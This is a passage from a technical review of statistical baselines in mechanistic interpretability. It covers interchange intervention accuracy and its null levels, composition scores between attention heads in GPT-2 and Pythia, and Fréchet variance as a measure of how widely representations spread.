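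| How the 256 units were obtained | IIA at p = 0.1 | IIA at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging units with learned maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Keeping random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With p = 0.1, a swap replaces only about a tenth of the units, so the answer usually stays the same and almost any reduction scores well. If a paper reported only 0.984, readers would not know that keeping random units scores 0.954.

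Researchers also have to choose what counts as the same output. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, explicitly makes the definition depend on the task. In Asiaee's experiment at p = 0.5, one setting scored 0.674 when only the predicted digit had to match and 0.578 when the measure compared predicted probabilities. The two measures gave indistinguishable scores at p = 0.2 and below.

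Swapping more dimensions usually raises the score, as in the equality experiment. But in a simple feedforward network, swapping an entire layer makes everything after it behave exactly as it would on the source input. IIA then measures only how often the algorithm's answer equals the source's answer, and does not show where the variable is.

Papers differ in whether they report the best run or the average. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three about 0.8. A reported maximum therefore needs a null distribution of maxima over the same number of runs.

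### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS restricts the alignment map to rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map can be arbitrarily complex and five assumptions hold:

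- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works roughly like a lookup table. Every input produces unique activations in every layer, so a flexible enough map can distinguish all inputs. A swap usually creates a combination of values that no ordinary input produces, so the map can send that combination to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, without affecting normal runs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. They argue that the assumptions are reasonable in practice, and they prove that the second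 assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: one that selects individual neurons, a linear map like that in DAS, and a reversible neural network, which can be highly non-linear.

On the equality task, linear maps reproduced the earlier pattern, with IIA falling sharply by the third layer. Non-linear maps gave near-perfect IIA at every layer for the two algorithms that compute equalities, so IIA no longer suggested that the variables were located in particular layers. With the most complex maps, a randomly initialised network reached over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with 50% for chance.

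Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map, despite the theorem. A follow-up experiment suggests that the map was too small to hold the lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data.

They then tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave the ball to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet with non-linear maps, IIA was near-perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, IIA with an eight-layer map was near-perfect at every stage of training, although the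 model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely and approached a perfect score only once training was complete.

There is growing evidence that networks encode some variables non-linearly, and restricting the map to linear functions may miss them. But allowing non-linear maps may make the score meaningless. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between. They say the Pythia results intuitively favour linear maps, but they cannot justify this formally.

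### Several algorithms for one network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several different parts of it. So even a perfect IIA for one algorithm leaves open which algorithm the network uses, unless the competing algorithms score lower under the same conditions.

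Sutter and colleagues tested this with networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to compute a logical formula that can be evaluated in two equivalent ways, much as ab + bc equals b(a + c). They used the 2022 training method to train one network to compute it the first way and another the second way, then scored both algorithms on both networks.

Training made each network store its algorithm's variables in the second layer. With linear maps at that layer, the algorithm the network had learned scored essentially 1.00, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75 on the first network and 0.65 on the second. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same. This supports using linear maps, at least for networks trained to store their variables in a simple form. It also means that on a balanced yes-or-no task, an algorithm the network was not trained to use can score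 0.75, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

### Restricting, generalising and subtracting

One response to the dilemma is to use a linear map and state that choice. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does this, citing the argument that a successful alignment shows less when the map is more flexible. Linearity also lets the researchers compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. But a linear map does not guarantee a meaningful score. Geiger and colleagues got raised scores from oversized random networks using only rotations, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task.

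Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used only new names in the test data, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well.

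This is the most encouraging result in the paper because it restores the difference between a trained and an untrained network even for complex maps, but it covers only one task and one model. In the equality experiment, the random network scored over 80% even though the test inputs were already new random vectors. Holding out data is therefore not enough by itself. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that would make a lookup table fail, and what that requires varies by task.

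Researchers can also subtract the score that the method achieves on a meaningless task, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted their control task to interventions on linguistic tasks, after an earlier study had found that a variant of DAS could produce substantial effects even on a randomly initialised model or with irrelevant labels. The *CausalGym* control keeps the two groups of inputs but replaces the two correct next words with arbitrary ones, "dog" and "give". A method that can steer the network to those words just as easily is probably creating the effect itself. As with probes, selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. The score here is an odds ratio, which measures how far the intervention shifts the network's preference from the base's next word towards the source's. It has a different scale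 from IIA, so a selectivity from *CausalGym* can't be compared with an IIA from another paper. The same subtraction would work for IIA if the researcher trained a new map for the control task with the same settings.

### Adjusting for the null

A difference such as 0.85 − 0.80 ignores how much room there was for improvement. To take this into account, a researcher can divide by the distance between the null and a perfect score:

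adjusted IIA = (IIA − null) / (1 − null).

The result is 0 when the score equals the null, 1 when the score is perfect, and negative when the score is below the null. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two human raters, has the same form. The first two rows of the table below are invented, and the others use results from above.

| Case | IIA | Null | Adjusted IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
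| Guessing between two balanced answers | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Same analysis on a random network | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| "p and q" network, against always answering False | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Digit network with merged units, p = 0.1, against random units | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.65 |
| Digit network with merged units, p = 0.5, against random units | 0.559 | 0.521 | 0.08 |

An adjusted score of 0.25 means that the alignment's accuracy is a quarter of the way from the null to a perfect score. The first two rows differ only in the null, so readers can't interpret an adjusted score unless the paper also names the null and reports its value.

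The formula also turns a perfect IIA into 1 even if the null was 0.99, and it divides by zero when the null is perfect. Non-linear maps on random Pythia models come close to this second case, where the right conclusion is that the test cannot distinguish anything. A high null also magnifies noise. With a null of 0.80, a one-point error in IIA becomes five points in the adjusted score, and with a null of 0.954 it becomes about 22. The adjustment does not cancel the effect of p either, since the same reduced network gets 0.65 in one of the two rows for the digit network and 0.08 in the other.

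### Pairs that share inputs

The usual standard error of a proportion is too small for IIA when swaps reuse the same inputs. In the earlier example of 9,900 swaps between 100 inputs, each input takes part in 198 swaps, so one unusual input can make all 198 fail.

Suppose 90% of all possible inputs are "good" and a swap succeeds exactly when both of its inputs are good. The true IIA is then 0.9², or 0.81. Treating the 9,900 swaps as independent gives a standard error of 0.004 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.82. But the result depends on how many of the 100 inputs are good, and that number has a standard deviation of 3 across samples. The correct standard error is therefore about 0.054, which gives an interval of roughly 0.70 to 0.92. Real swaps won't follow such a strict rule, but any tendency for failures to cluster on particular inputs also makes the interval that assumes independence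 too narrow.

The bootstrap handles this if the researcher resamples inputs instead of swaps:

1. Draw 100 inputs from the original 100, with replacement.
2. Collect the swaps between the drawn inputs, leaving out any swap of an input with itself or its own copy.
3. Compute IIA from those swaps.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The network does not have to run again, because the outcomes are already known. The interval reflects only the variation from the choice of test inputs. To include the variation from training the map, the researcher would have to retrain it with new seeds and new training data.

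Drawing two fresh inputs for every swap is simpler and makes the swaps independent, as Asiaee's intervals require. With the most basic interval, 738 swaps are enough to estimate IIA to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, whatever the true value. Other intervals in the paper remain valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look clear, which would invalidate an ordinary interval.

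Asiaee also recommends comparing two alignments on the same swaps. In such a comparison at p = 0.5, merged units scored about 0.033 higher than random units. The basic method gave a margin of ±0.067, too wide to confirm the difference, while a method that adapts to the observed variance gave ±0.016.

### Subsets where an algorithm holds

An IIA of 0.78 might mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that the network's ordinary mistakes do not count against the algorithm. They then link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of all pairs are linked. The algorithm holds almost fully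 within such a group. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group, which tests whether the division extends beyond the inputs used to find it.

The first case is a GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. At one location in the network, DAS found an IIA of about 0.78 for the final answer. The method revealed a group consisting mostly of inputs where "A and B" is false. The answer for those inputs is simply C, so a location that stores only C appears to store the answer. The score of 0.78 combined results from this group with results from the remaining inputs. Repeating the procedure recovered the full structure of the formula.

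The second case examines how Gemma-2-2B finds an item in a list of ten groups, such as who filled which cup. The proposed algorithm looks up the item by its position. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The well-explained group was mostly questions about the first three positions and the last, which matches an earlier finding that the model uses position mostly near the ends of a list. A classifier using the model's internal features selected new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

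The third case, a representation in Llama-3.1-8B of the language spoken in a city, needs more caution. Overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was around 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. If every city in a group has the same language, no swap within the group should change the answer. A swap with no effect would count as correct, so the null IIA within the group is close to 100% and the 98% is weak evidence that the representation encodes language. Li and colleagues conclude that it separates a few major languages but does not capture language in general.

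The method also selects its groups by their success, and even randomly placed links would form some dense groups. Group size therefore needs its own null distribution, for example from running the same search on randomly rearranged links. The classifier test gives some protection, since groups formed by chance would be hard to predict from the inputs.

### Values that researchers have called good

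| Source | IIA | How the authors describe it | What supports the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues (2022) | 1.00 | The algorithm explains the network | The definition, when the test covers every pair |
| Geiger and colleagues (2023), equality task | 1.00 | Perfect alignment | A rival algorithm near 0.50, and 0.60 for a search over neurons |
| Geiger and colleagues (2023), BERT | 1.00 | Perfect alignment | Little or no success when swapping individual neurons, though a rival algorithm reached 0.96 |
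| Asiaee | 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 | Targets for certifying high fidelity | Confidence intervals around the score, but no derivation of the targets |
| Li and colleagues | 0.98 of pairs in a group | Nearly consistent | Tolerance for a few failed swaps, and lower computing cost |
| Sutter and colleagues | Over 0.80 | High, on a random network | Chance at 0.50 |

The definition alone gives a meaning only to a score of 1.00, and that meaning applies strictly to the pairs tested. The best evidence for what a lower score means comes from scoring rival algorithms with the same map and data. In the BERT experiment, the score was 0.50 above chance but only 0.04 above the rival's.

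Li and colleagues describe their score of 0.78 as clearly above chance but far from sufficient to claim that the location stores the answer throughout. Their caution is consistent with the experiment on the two equivalent formulas, where the algorithm the network had not been trained to use scored about 0.75.

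## Composition scores between attention heads

A composition score measures how much one attention head reads from the residual stream directions that an earlier head writes to. Researchers compute it from the weights alone, so unlike interchange intervention accuracy, it does not depend on which inputs they swap. Unusually for interpretability, its chance level is known exactly. But in trained networks, most pairs of heads score far from that level, so a score above chance is weak evidence for any particular connection.

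### Query, key and value composition

An attention head has four weight matrices. At each token position, three of them read the residual stream and produce a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. It then averages the values, weighted by attention, and the fourth matrix writes the result back to the stream. An earlier head can therefore influence a later head's queries, keys or values.

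| Composition | What the earlier head changes | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Query | What the later head looks for | An inhibition head steers a mover head away from copying a particular name |
| Key | What each position offers for matching | A previous-token head marks each position with the token before it, so that an induction head can find it |
| Value | What the later head copies | A head that detects repeated tokens passes this information to an inhibition head |

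The query and value examples come from the earlier name-completion task (Anna, Tom and the ball), called indirect object identification. Mover heads copy a name to the output, and inhibition heads stop the mover heads from copying the repeated name.

The score uses two products of these matrices. W_QK combines the query and key matrices and determines how strongly one position attends to another. W_OV combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head writes in response to what it reads. Both have d rows and d columns, where d is the width of the residual stream (768 in GPT-2 small). The score, which dates from 2021, is

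C = ||RW|| / (||R|| ||W||).

W is the writer's W_OV. R is the reader's W_QK for key composition, W_QK transposed for query composition, and W_OV for value composition. The double bars are the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the reader responds to what the writer can write, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of both matrices.

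C is 0 when the reader ignores everything the writer can write. If each matrix has just one direction, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. For matrices with several directions, Wang proves that

C² = sum over all k and l of p_k × q_l × cos²θ_kl,

where p_k is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, q_l is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th output direction, and θ_kl is the angle between them.

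Most pairs of heads therefore can't score near 1. A head in GPT-2 small has up to 64 directions. If two heads spread their weight evenly over the same 64, they overlap perfectly, but each direction of the reading head matches only one of the writing head's 64, so C² is 1/64 and C is 0.125. A score that looks small may be the highest that a pair of heads could reach.

### The chance level

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" introduced the score and, by default, subtracted the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. This corrects for the average chance score but not for how much chance scores vary. A software bug affected the paper's original diagram of the scores in a two-layer model. The software reordered the matrices in the product, which preserves some quantities, such as the eigenvalues, but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected diagram showed more composition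 between heads.

Wang's null model applies a random rotation to one of the trained matrices. The rotation preserves the strength of each direction (its singular value) and randomises only how the two heads line up. The expected value of C² is then exactly 1/d.

This is because each cos²θ in the formula is the squared component of a unit vector from the reader along a direction from the writer. The squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes add up to 1. Under a random rotation, all axes are equivalent, so each squared component has an expected value of 1/d. C² is a weighted average of the cos²θ terms, with weights that add up to 1, so its expected value is also 1/d, whatever the weights are.

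| Width of the stream | Chance level of C² | Its square root | C² at C = 0.05, as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.00130 | 0.036 | 1.9 |
| 4,096 (Pythia-6.9B) | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 10.2 |

Raw composition scores (C) cannot be compared directly between models of different widths, because the chance level depends on the width d. Multiplying C² by d puts chance at 1 in every model. On this scale, a raw score of 0.05 becomes about 2 in GPT-2 small and 10 in Pythia-6.9B. The maximum still differs between models. For two heads that spread their weight evenly over the same directions, it is 12 in GPT-2 small, whose heads have 64 directions, and 32 in Pythia-6.9B, whose heads have 128.

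### The variance and the z-score

Unlike the average, the spread of chance scores depends on how the heads distribute their weight. Wang gives an exact variance, which in terms of the shares p and q is

variance of C² = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (sum of p² − 1/d) × (sum of q² − 1/d).

As before, the z-score is the distance from the chance level, C² − 1/d, divided by the square root of this variance.

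The sum of p² is 1 for a head that uses a single direction and 1/n for a head that uses n directions equally. With C = 0.05 and d = 768, the formula gives:

| Directions used equally by each side | Standard deviation of C² under rotation | z | Highest possible C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00184 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.00023 | 5.3 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 45 | 0.125 |

With a single direction on each side, random rotations produce a C of at least 0.05 about 17% of the time. With 64 directions, accidental alignments and misalignments average out, and 0.05 is far outside the range that random rotations produce. A large z need not mean a large effect, as in the earlier accuracy example.

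In one of Wang's examples, the alignment between two heads is only moderately stronger than chance, yet random rotation would practically never produce it. The writer is head 7 in layer 4, the reader is head 10 in layer 8, and z is 15.7. If these heads were perfectly perpendicular, z would be −36, so C² is 1 + 15.7/36, or 1.44, times the chance level, and C is about 0.043.

### Most trained pairs are far from chance

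Wang scored every pair of heads in seven models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Averaged over the three types of composition, between 70% and 89% of each model's pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance. The table gives the share of pairs with z of at least 2, followed by the share with z of −2 or lower:

| Model | Key composition | Query composition | Value composition |
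|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B, trained | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

The first row checks the formula's calibration. Random weights have no preferred orientation, so a correct formula should put about 2% of pairs in each tail, and this one does. The large shares in the other rows must therefore come from training.

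A surprising number of pairs score below chance, meaning that the directions the later head reads are closer to perpendicular to those the earlier head writes than they would be if oriented at random. A test only for high scores would miss these pairs. They are most common in value composition, and Wang leaves the reason open. They also appear later in training than above-chance pairs. In Pythia-160m, 61% of key-composition pairs were above chance after 1,000 steps, and none were below. The share below chance reached 17% by step 4,000 and was 27% at the end of training.

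### The rotation null and the empirical null

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each pair has three types of composition, which gives 28,512 candidate connections. Of these, 47% (about 13,400) have a z of at least 2 under the rotation null, which is far too many to single out a circuit. A somewhat stricter threshold would not help much, because the median z among those 13,400 connections is between 15 and 18, depending on the type of composition.

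Under the rotation null, a head is equally likely to use any direction of the residual stream, but trained networks use some directions much more than others. If many heads read from and write to the same directions, most pairs will overlap more than randomly oriented heads would, even pairs with no special relationship.

Wang therefore selects connections with an empirical null, which takes the typical trained pair as its reference:

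1. Group the candidates by type of composition and by the number of layers between the two heads. In GPT-2 small this gives 33 groups.
2. In each group, find the median C and estimate the spread from the median distance to that median.
3. Compute a new z for each candidate from its own group's median and spread, and convert it to a p-value with the normal distribution.
4. Apply the false-discovery-rate correction described earlier.

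This leaves the 1,051 connections mentioned earlier, or 3.7% of the candidates. When Wang used the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead of the median-based estimates, the strongest connections inflated the estimated spread by up to five times, and 61% of the selected connections were no longer selected.

| | Rotation null | Empirical null |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do these heads line up better than randomly oriented heads with the same singular values? | Do these heads line up unusually well for trained heads of the same type and distance? |
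| Candidates that pass in GPT-2 small | 47% | 3.7% |
| Main assumption | Every direction of the stream is equally likely | Most pairs in the group have no special connection |
| Best use | Testing whether training aligned the heads | Making a shortlist for experiments |

The empirical null fails when strong connections are the norm. For example, nearly every head reads the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. A typical score between a head and the embeddings therefore reflects a real connection, which an empirical null would treat as background. Wang selects no connections in this group and instead reports scores relative to random rotations.

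The empirical null also makes it harder to compare models. If training doubled every C in a group, the median and spread would double too, and the same pairs would pass. In Pythia-2.8B, the procedure selects 115,164 of 1,523,712 candidates, or 7.6%. This is twice the share in GPT-2 small, which means that a larger share of its candidates stand out from their own group, not that its heads are twice as strongly coupled.

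### Scoring single components

A composition score for a whole head can miss communication that uses only a few directions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. The composition scores of these pairs were not reliably higher than those of random heads. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one, and scored the components separately.

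The signal became much clearer, with one component of an inhibition head in layer 8 scoring five standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with a mover head in layer 9. The null distribution here is the scores of the head's other components. The highest of 64 normally distributed values is usually two to three standard deviations above the average, so five is unusual, although component scores may not be normally distributed.

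They also tested whether these components affect the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the top-scoring component from one inhibition head at a time generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although one of the four heads had little effect. When they instead kept only one component in each inhibition head, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the top-scoring components and to 0.04 with the components that had the largest singular values. The channel was therefore not the strongest direction of these heads, which helps explain why a score that weights directions by strength did not detect it.

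The method did not work for every known connection. Merullo and colleagues found no outlying component in the key composition between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5. In Wang's whole-head scores, the same previous-token head ranks first among the heads that write to each of the five induction heads. A connection spread over many directions could produce both results. A researcher who uses only one of the two methods may therefore miss connections that the other finds.

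### Directions without strengths

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) instead uses a measure that ignores strength and depends only on the 64-dimensional spaces that the heads write to and read from. The measure runs from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 64 for identical ones, and is roughly the number of directions the spaces share. By the same rotation argument, its chance level in GPT-2 small is 64²/768, or about 5.3.

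Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were only −0.25 to 0.19. Part of this drop is a selection effect, since choosing pairs that score high on at least one measure lowers the correlation. Still, the two measures rank different pairs at the top, and researchers mostly look at the top pairs. The highest-scoring pairs on the new measure included more heads from the known name-completion circuit, which is evidence for the new measure, but mainly on one well-studied task.

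Wang keeps the strengths because they show how much a head amplifies each direction. The two choices define different quantities, and neither is wrong. The forum post *formalizing composition* likewise treats the Frobenius-norm score as one of several possible ways to measure composition.

Researchers using the same formula can get different composition scores for the same two heads if they preprocess the weights differently. A normalisation step rescales the residual stream before a head reads it, and many researchers multiply the fixed part of that step into the head's reading matrices. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that such preprocessing changed composition scores substantially.

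Many models, including Pythia, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions in the text. Merullo and colleagues say that query and key composition cannot be computed cleanly in such models, because no single W_QK matrix describes the head. Wang's formulas omit this rotation, so the query and key results for Pythia rest on a simplification that the GPT-2 results do not.

### Alignment and actual use

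Wang describes the map of composition scores as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". The formula leaves out several things that determine whether a connection matters:

- **The size of the signal.** Dividing the writer's output matrix by 1,000 leaves C unchanged, although the later head would then receive almost nothing from it.
- **The inputs.** On the texts a researcher cares about, the earlier head may rarely write along the shared directions.
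- **The other components.** Another head may write the opposite signal to the same directions and cancel the first.
- **The reader's response.** A change in a query or key may hardly affect attention if one position already receives nearly all of it.

Merullo and colleagues found a possible example in one component of a layer-8 head, which had a high composition score with the layer-9 mover head. Removing the component changed the mover head's preference between the names by less than 0.01. The component may still matter for other texts, since the head often attends to words that could plausibly come next. But when the researchers added a large multiple of the component's output to the residual stream, the mover head's attention to those words rose only slightly on average, and the results varied from text to text.

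Wang measured activations to test whether aligned MLP neurons in GPT-2 small are active together. For a pair of neurons, C is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. The model has about 623 million such pairs. If the directions were random, the expected number of pairs with a cosine above 0.23 would be 0.07, but the trained model has 78,861. For the most strongly aligned pairs, the median absolute correlation between the two neurons' activations on ordinary text was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that the model uses some of these connections, although two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same input.

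For attention heads, the main evidence is the ablation described earlier, in which Wang switched off 30 heads by fixing their outputs at their averages. These heads form one of five groups that a clustering algorithm found in the network of 1,051 selected connections, and they include all five known induction heads. Wang also switched off parts of the group and measured the loss of induction gain each time. Each set of heads has its own random controls, again matched layer by layer:

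| Heads removed | Number | Gain lost | Median of five random controls | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Whole group except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The last two rows are good evidence that the weights identified heads involved in copying, including some that a search for individual induction heads would miss. The third row is less convincing because removing the 24 other heads eliminated 13.5% of the gain, while removing one random set of the same size eliminated 36.1%. The 24 heads appear important only when the previous-token head is also removed. Wang attributes such combined effects to redundancy, with some heads compensating when others fail.

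The experiment supports the group as a whole but not each connection within it, because fixing a head's output cuts that head off from every later component. To test one connection, a researcher would have to remove the earlier head's contribution from the input of a single later head and leave everything else unchanged. Wang chose this group because it contained heads with a known function, and did not study what the other four groups do.

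Good controls become harder to find in larger models, because the groups grow. In Pythia-2.8B, the group has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing it eliminated 97.1% of the gain. Removing random sets with the same number of heads per layer eliminated 90.5%, but these sets had to include 222 heads from the group because some layers had too few others. Removing random sets of the same size from outside the group eliminated only 2.9%, so the number of heads removed can't explain the loss, but these sets don't match the group layer by layer. In GPT-2 large, where the group has 184 heads, removing either kind of control set eliminated more than 20% of the gain. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing the layer-matched controls did almost as much damage as removing the group.

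## Fréchet variance and other measures of spread and similarity

Composition scores compare two attention heads, but researchers also ask how widely a set of representations is spread, for example whether a network represents a word in much the same way in every context. Fréchet variance measures this spread and works with any distance between representations. Few interpretability papers report it, and researchers have not agreed on what value counts as large or small.

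### Definition

For n points x₁ to xₙ and a distance D, the Fréchet mean is the centre c with the smallest average squared distance to the points. The Fréchet variance is that smallest average:

V = minimum over c of (1/n) × sum of D(xᵢ, c)².

With ordinary Euclidean distance, both quantities are familiar. If m is the ordinary average of the points, then for any centre c

average of |xᵢ − c|² = average of |xᵢ − m|² + |m − c|².

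The last term is zero only when c = m, so the Fréchet mean is the ordinary average. V is then the total variance, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2) have their mean at (1, 1). The squared distance from each point to the mean is 2, so V = 2, with each coordinate contributing 1.

Researchers need a different distance to compare things other than positions. They can compare directions by the angle between two vectors. They can compare subspaces by combining the angles between matching directions, as *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) does to measure how much a model's representations turn from one layer to the next. They often compare probability distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

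Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, treat a word made of several tokens as an ordered sequence of vectors, and a concept as the Fréchet mean of the words that express it. They found that words project positively onto their own concepts, while random sequences project close to zero. They do not report the Fréchet variance, which would measure how tightly a concept's words cluster.

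The Fréchet mean is not always unique. If half the vectors point one way and half point the opposite way, every direction perpendicular to them is a Fréchet mean. V is still well defined and equals (π/2)², or about 2.47 square radians.

### Why raw values differ between studies

The choice of distance changes both the value and the units of the Fréchet variance. The term "spherical variance" also has two meanings. Some researchers use it for the mean squared angle to the Fréchet mean. *Keep your distance* (2025) uses it for a measure based on the length of the average of the unit vectors, which cannot exceed 1. The vectors in the previous example have a spherical variance of 2.47 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

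Other choices also matter:

| Change | Effect on V with Euclidean distance | Effect on V with angles |
|---|---|---|
| Double every activation | Four times as large | None |
| Widen the network from 768 to 4,096, with the same variance per coordinate | 5.3 times as large | Almost none for uniformly random directions |
| Use 10 independent points instead of very many | 10% lower on average | About 1.56 instead of 2.47 for random directions |

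The last row arises because the centre is fitted to the same points. In a wide network, random directions are nearly perpendicular, and each of n such vectors makes an angle of about arccos(1/√n) with their average. Squaring that angle gives the chance level of V, which is 1.56 for 10 vectors, 2.16 for 100 and 2.37 for 1,000.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows how layer and sample size affect the spread of concept activation vectors, which are directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. The paper computed these vectors in ten independent runs and summed the variances of their coordinates, which amounts to a Euclidean Fréchet variance. In BERT, this variance was about 2.42/N at one layer and 3.27/N at another, where N is the number of random examples per run. It was therefore about a third higher at the second layer for the same N, and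 increasing N from 100 to 1,000 divided it by ten.

A Euclidean V can also mostly reflect directions that have little effect on the network's output. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that GPT-2 models concentrate their final-layer variance in a few directions, while Pythia and Qwen models spread it more widely. Steering along the eight directions with the most variance moved the output only a fifth as much as steering along random directions.

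### A published value with a reference

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, are unusual in giving a reference value. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about, for example, the word's category or sensory properties. For each word, they subtracted the neutral representation from the other one and kept only the direction of the difference. Across models and layers, the Fréchet variance of these directions was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, compared with about 2.47 for uniformly random directions. (With 1,000 words the chance level is about 2.37, as above, which makes little difference here.)

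Hu and colleagues take this as confirmation that no single direction dominates, and also report that the leading principal component explains only 7–15% of the variance. But the square roots of 0.43 and 0.75 correspond to typical angles of 38 and 50 degrees from the centre, whereas random directions would be close to 90 degrees away. This suggests a strong shared direction, which principal component analysis can miss because it normally subtracts the average first.

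Every word moved between the same two prompts, so we should expect the shifts to share some direction. This makes uniformly random directions a weak null for claims about concepts. Replacing the neutral prompt with an arbitrary one of similar length would give a closer comparison.

The study's comparisons between words do not need a reference value. In four models, the directions for more concrete words lay closer to the centre, with rank correlations between −0.21 and −0.41.

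### The share of variance that groups explain

If the points fall into groups, such as words with related meanings, a researcher can compare the spread within groups with the total:

share explained = (V of all points − average V within groups) / V of all points,

where larger groups count for more in the average. Doubling every activation multiplies both parts of the fraction by four and leaves the share unchanged. With Euclidean distance, this is the R² from predicting each point by its group's average.

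The chance level of this share is above zero because even arbitrary groups have slightly different averages. With Euclidean distance, shuffling the group labels gives an average share of exactly (k − 1)/(n − 1) for k groups and n points. That is 0.18 for ten groups of five points and 0.009 for ten groups of 100. The adjustment used earlier for interchange intervention accuracy, (score − null)/(1 − null), changes a share of 0.30 to 0.14 for the groups of five and 0.29 for the groups of 100.

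For some distances, the Fréchet mean is slow to compute or can only be approximated. *ANOVA for Data in Metric Spaces, with Applications to Spatial Point Patterns* (Müller, Schuhmacher and Mateu, 2022) reviews alternatives that use only pairwise distances. A share computed this way has a chance level of (k − 1)/(n − 1) for any distance.

### Fréchet analysis of variance

*Fréchet Analysis Of Variance For Random Objects* (Dubey and Müller, 2017) develops a significance test for groups of points and applies it to mortality data and brain scans. It also proves that, under mild conditions, the standard error of the Fréchet variance V is about σ/√n in large samples, where σ is the standard deviation of the squared distances to the centre. If V = 0.50 and σ = 0.30 for 100 independent points, the standard error is 0.03 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.44 to 0.56.

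The test looks for differences in both spread and centre. For two groups, the statistic is

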